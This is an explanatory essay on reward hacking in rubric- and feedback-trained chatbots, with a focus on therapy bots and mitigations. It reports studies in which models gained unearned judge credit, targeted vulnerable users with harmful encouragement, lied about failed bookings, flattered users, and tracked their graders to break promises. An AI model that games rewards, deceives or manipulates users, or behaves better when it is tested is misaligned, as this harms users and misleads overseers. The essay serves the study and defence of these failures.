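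That work is now four years old, and developers often train on rubrics instead, with an AI judge checking each criterion. A rubric looks harder to exploit because it states what a good answer contains. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and science questions. They trained a model against either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one, and had a panel of three leading models from different companies check the results. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria, a rate that would be acceptable in many studies of AI judges.

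Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. At first, all three panel members rejected 39% of these medical criteria. By the end they rejected 65%, so most of the credit the model was newly gaining was unearned. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The judges made mundane mistakes, often giving full credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied what the criterion required. Under the rubric for Colin, for example, a reply that asked what had happened but not whether everyone was safe might get all five points. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes replies that gained credit by stating that they were correct, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that pad their answers to satisfy completeness criteria.

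A better judge did not fix flaws in the rubric itself. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare replies without the rubric, the judges preferred the model from before training, even though its rubric scores were lower. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubric rewarded replies for including things and contained too little about whether those things were right. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found a similar trade-off within rubrics, with some aspects of quality falling systematically as the total score rose. A therapy chatbot's total score could likewise rise because it suggests more exercises, while it gets worse at noticing that the client is frightened.

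Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw the same rise and fall when they tested a medically trained model on difficult health questions from HealthBench. The model's score from a stronger judge not used in training peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same replies kept rising, reaching 72%. Even if the stronger judge was too harsh throughout, that would not explain why its scores fell while the training judge's rose.

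As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step so that no single criterion always earned a reward. On science questions, this raised the average late-training score from 50.4% to about 57%. The score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy.

### Training on what users like

All these experiments used AI judges, but a chatbot company can also train on free feedback from its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of doing so in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In their therapy setting, a simulated user described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and another language model decided whether that user would give the chatbot's reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained a small, safety-trained model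 on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, violence and theft. More worryingly, when only 2% of the users did so, it learned to recognise them from their background descriptions, encouraged their harmful plans, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An evaluator who read 100 random conversations would see two of these users on average and might easily see none.

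Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced it in the therapy setting but improved scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In a booking task, however, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

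These users were simulated, and the researchers gave the susceptible ones traits such as gullibility. The chatbot still learned to target the susceptible users when their descriptions did not call them gullible, but the study can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice.

Five months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users, which it described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

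The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably made the flattery worse. Its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

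OpenAI's tests of the update before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the good results against these testers' concerns. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have settled the matter, because it measured whether people liked the model, and the problem was that the model was too likeable.

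### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can score well because it has learned to do the task, or because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for separating them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's said the reverse.

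Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. With an early version, the copy trained to expect rewards for finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy broke it 24% of the time. With a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the documents' description of the grader affected the late version's honesty much more.

This work by Apollo Research and OpenAI mostly concerns coding, and they did not test the released o3. Still, it suggests a problem for anyone who tests therapy chatbots. If a chatbot has learned to track its graders, it may behave best in conversations that resemble a test, such as one in which a simulated client mentions suicide in the second message.

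### TherapyGym

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot, the small open model Qwen3-4B, on ratings of therapy skill and then asked clinicians to check the result. The chatbot talked with a simulated client played by another small model, which received one of about 13,000 invented profiles of a person's history, beliefs and current trouble. Each conversation had five messages from each side.

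An AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then scored the whole conversation on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. It also checked for four kinds of safety failure: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or severe difficulty with daily functioning. Huang and colleagues left two of the scale's 11 skills out of the reward because human raters had agreed too little about them. They divided the other scores by six, so that each ran from 0 to 1, and calculated:

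reward = sum of nine skill scores − 0.1 × number of kinds of safety failure

In the paper's published formula, the skill scores are added up, so one safety failure lowers the reward by 0.1, less than a one-step drop on a single skill (0.17). A caption in the paper suggests the scores are averaged instead, in which case a failure lowers the reward by as much as five or six such steps. Either way, a skilful enough conversation can earn a good reward despite failing to address a crisis.

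Training used 17,920 conversations, took under four and a half hours and cost about $700. Two practitioners trained in CBT then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. Huang and colleagues also had several other raters score conversations from both versions.

| Rater | Skill before training | Skill after training |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge used in training | 0.16 | 0.59 |
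| Two CBT practitioners | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One outside clinician | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The practitioners' average rating rose from about 0.9 to 3.4 on the scale's original range of 0 to 6. This is good evidence against the failure that Mahmoud and colleagues found with their weak judge, where the training judge recorded gains that better judges did not. The two practitioners co-wrote the paper and might have recognised the trained model's style, but the outside clinician, who did not help develop the model, gave ratings that rose even more, though for only 20 conversations.

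The improvement also appeared with two simulated clients not used in training and on the two skills left out of the reward. Inserting CBT jargon into 320 conversations did not raise the judge's scores, so the chatbot's improvement probably did not come just from using such terms.

In the practitioners' ratings, the average rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20 after training. This figure averages four rates, one of which was zero throughout, so it doesn't mean that one conversation in five was unsafe. The practitioners found that the trained model still failed to address a crisis in 20% of conversations (down from 50%) and impaired functioning in 40% (down from 80%). The rate for abuse stayed at 20%. The AI judge's ratings showed a larger overall improvement, from 0.38 to 0.13, so they somewhat underestimated the trained model's safety failures.

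Huang and colleagues also trained a version without the safety penalty. According to the AI judge, its skill score rose to 0.53, but its rate of safety failures was 0.43, more than three times the rate with the penalty. The chatbot had become much better at setting agendas and asking for feedback but no better at responding to danger, so an evaluator who looked only at the skill score would have considered this version a success.

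Human ratings can't rule out that a chatbot scores higher without helping anyone, because the practitioners used the same scale as the AI judge. In human therapists, competence had a correlation of 0.17 with outcome at best. That correlation comes from people who became skilful through years of training and practice. A chatbot optimised for the scale may show the same behaviour without whatever made those therapists effective, which would be extremal or causal Goodhart. For example, it could set a faultless agenda for a conversation Colin didn't want to have. Huang and colleagues say that their results do not establish symptom improvement or benefits to real patients.

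In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) used comparisons instead of scores. An AI judge read two chatbots' sessions with the same simulated client and chose the better session, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. After training against this reward model, their chatbot won 62 comparisons for every 25 it lost to its earlier version. They tested it on 100 new client profiles, which guards against memorised answers. But new profiles do not reveal a preference that affects all of the judge's choices, so this result needs a human check like the one Huang and colleagues carried out.

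### Recovery targets in England

For years, England's talking-therapy service had a national target that half of treated clients should recover. Clients counted as recovered if they scored above the cut-off for depression or anxiety at the start of treatment and below both cut-offs at the end. The national recovery rate has been around 50% since 2017.

A service can raise its recovery rate without helping more people. Suppose it treats 1,000 clients and 500 recover, a rate of 50%. If it instead sends the 100 most severely ill clients elsewhere, and 20 of them would have recovered, its rate rises to 53% (480 out of 900), although it has helped 20 fewer people. It could also raise its rate by ending treatment as soon as a client's score falls below the cut-off, or by encouraging clients to think positively just before they fill in the form.

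There is little public evidence of how often this happens. Some therapists have described pressure from managers to improve their figures, but such accounts can't show how common it is. Scott (2018), in *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT)*, interviewed 90 former clients using a standard diagnostic interview and judged that only 9.2% had fully recovered, far below the official rate. But one psychologist did all the assessments, and the clients had made personal-injury claims, so they were not typical. A diagnostic interview also applies a different standard from a questionnaire, so the two could give different results even if every service were honest.

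The case for the targets is stronger than critics sometimes allow. They gave services a reason to collect scores at every session and made it possible to compare places. *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services* (Clark and colleagues, 2018) found better results in areas with shorter waits, more sessions per client and fewer missed appointments. Results were also better where services treated a larger share of the people referred to them. If services achieved high rates mainly by turning away difficult clients, one would expect the opposite. Clark helped to found the programme, and the comparison is observational, but it used public data that others can check.

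The NHS has also made the target harder to game. Since 2024 its main national goal has been reliable recovery, so a client whose PHQ-9 score falls from 10 to 9 no longer counts as a success, because that change is well within measurement error. This stops services from getting credit for trivial changes near the cut-off, but they can still choose easier clients or coach people on filling in the form.

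A manager who wants to manipulate a recovery rate has to think of a method and persuade colleagues to go along with it, and some of them will object. Training a chatbot on the same rate removes these obstacles, because training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the rate, without anyone having to decide to cheat.

### What developers can do about it

The most useful safeguard is an outcome that is never used in training. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a simple version with three AI judges from different companies, two of which influenced training while the third only checked the results. For a therapy chatbot, the held-out outcome should be less directly tied to the conversation than another AI judge's opinion. If the developers train on rated skill, they could hold out the number of days clients work, or clients' progress on goals they set with someone else before using the chatbot.

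Like any held-out set, this outcome loses its value if developers keep choosing the version that does best on it. An outside body could hold the data and report only whether a version passed.

Independent raters are cheaper, and they catch gains that appear only in the training judge's scores. TherapyGym's use of an outside clinician is a good example to follow, though several clinicians would be better. But raters who use the same scale will miss what it leaves out, so some of them should read the conversations without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues discovered that their rubric had gone wrong only by asking for judgments made without it.

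Combining several measures reduces the effect of each one's error. In the earlier example, a score of 3 implied an expected value of 1.5. If that score were instead the average of three measures with independent errors of the same size, the error variance would be a third as large and the expected value would be 2.25. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists combinations of reward models among the common defences against over-optimisation. But the benefit depends on the errors being independent. Three questionnaires filled in by the same client share the client's response shift, and three AI judges may all give higher scores to long replies. A questionnaire, a sleep diary and a partner's opinion would make a better set.

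If developers combine the measures in a weighted sum, a chatbot can make up for ignoring a crisis by setting excellent homework. A minimum standard for each measure prevents this. Developers should also apply these standards separately to the clients who might be easiest to harm, because an excellent average can hide poor treatment of them, as it would have with Williams's chatbot.

Finally, developers can optimise less, by stopping training early or penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can get very large rewards from a few exploits while hardly changing otherwise. They note that capping the reward prevents this particular failure.

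It is hard to know when to stop training. Yang and colleagues could see the peak at step 240 because they had a better judge to check against every 20 steps. A therapy developer whose better measure is clients' health after eight weeks can't run a trial that often, but could run one on a few versions. Clients who agreed to take part would be randomly assigned to a lightly, moderately or heavily trained chatbot, all of which had passed the same safety checks. Assuming a standard deviation of 5, the trial would need about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference on the PHQ-9 between any two versions. That is nearly 1,200 people in all, fewer than in the Mindsurf trial.
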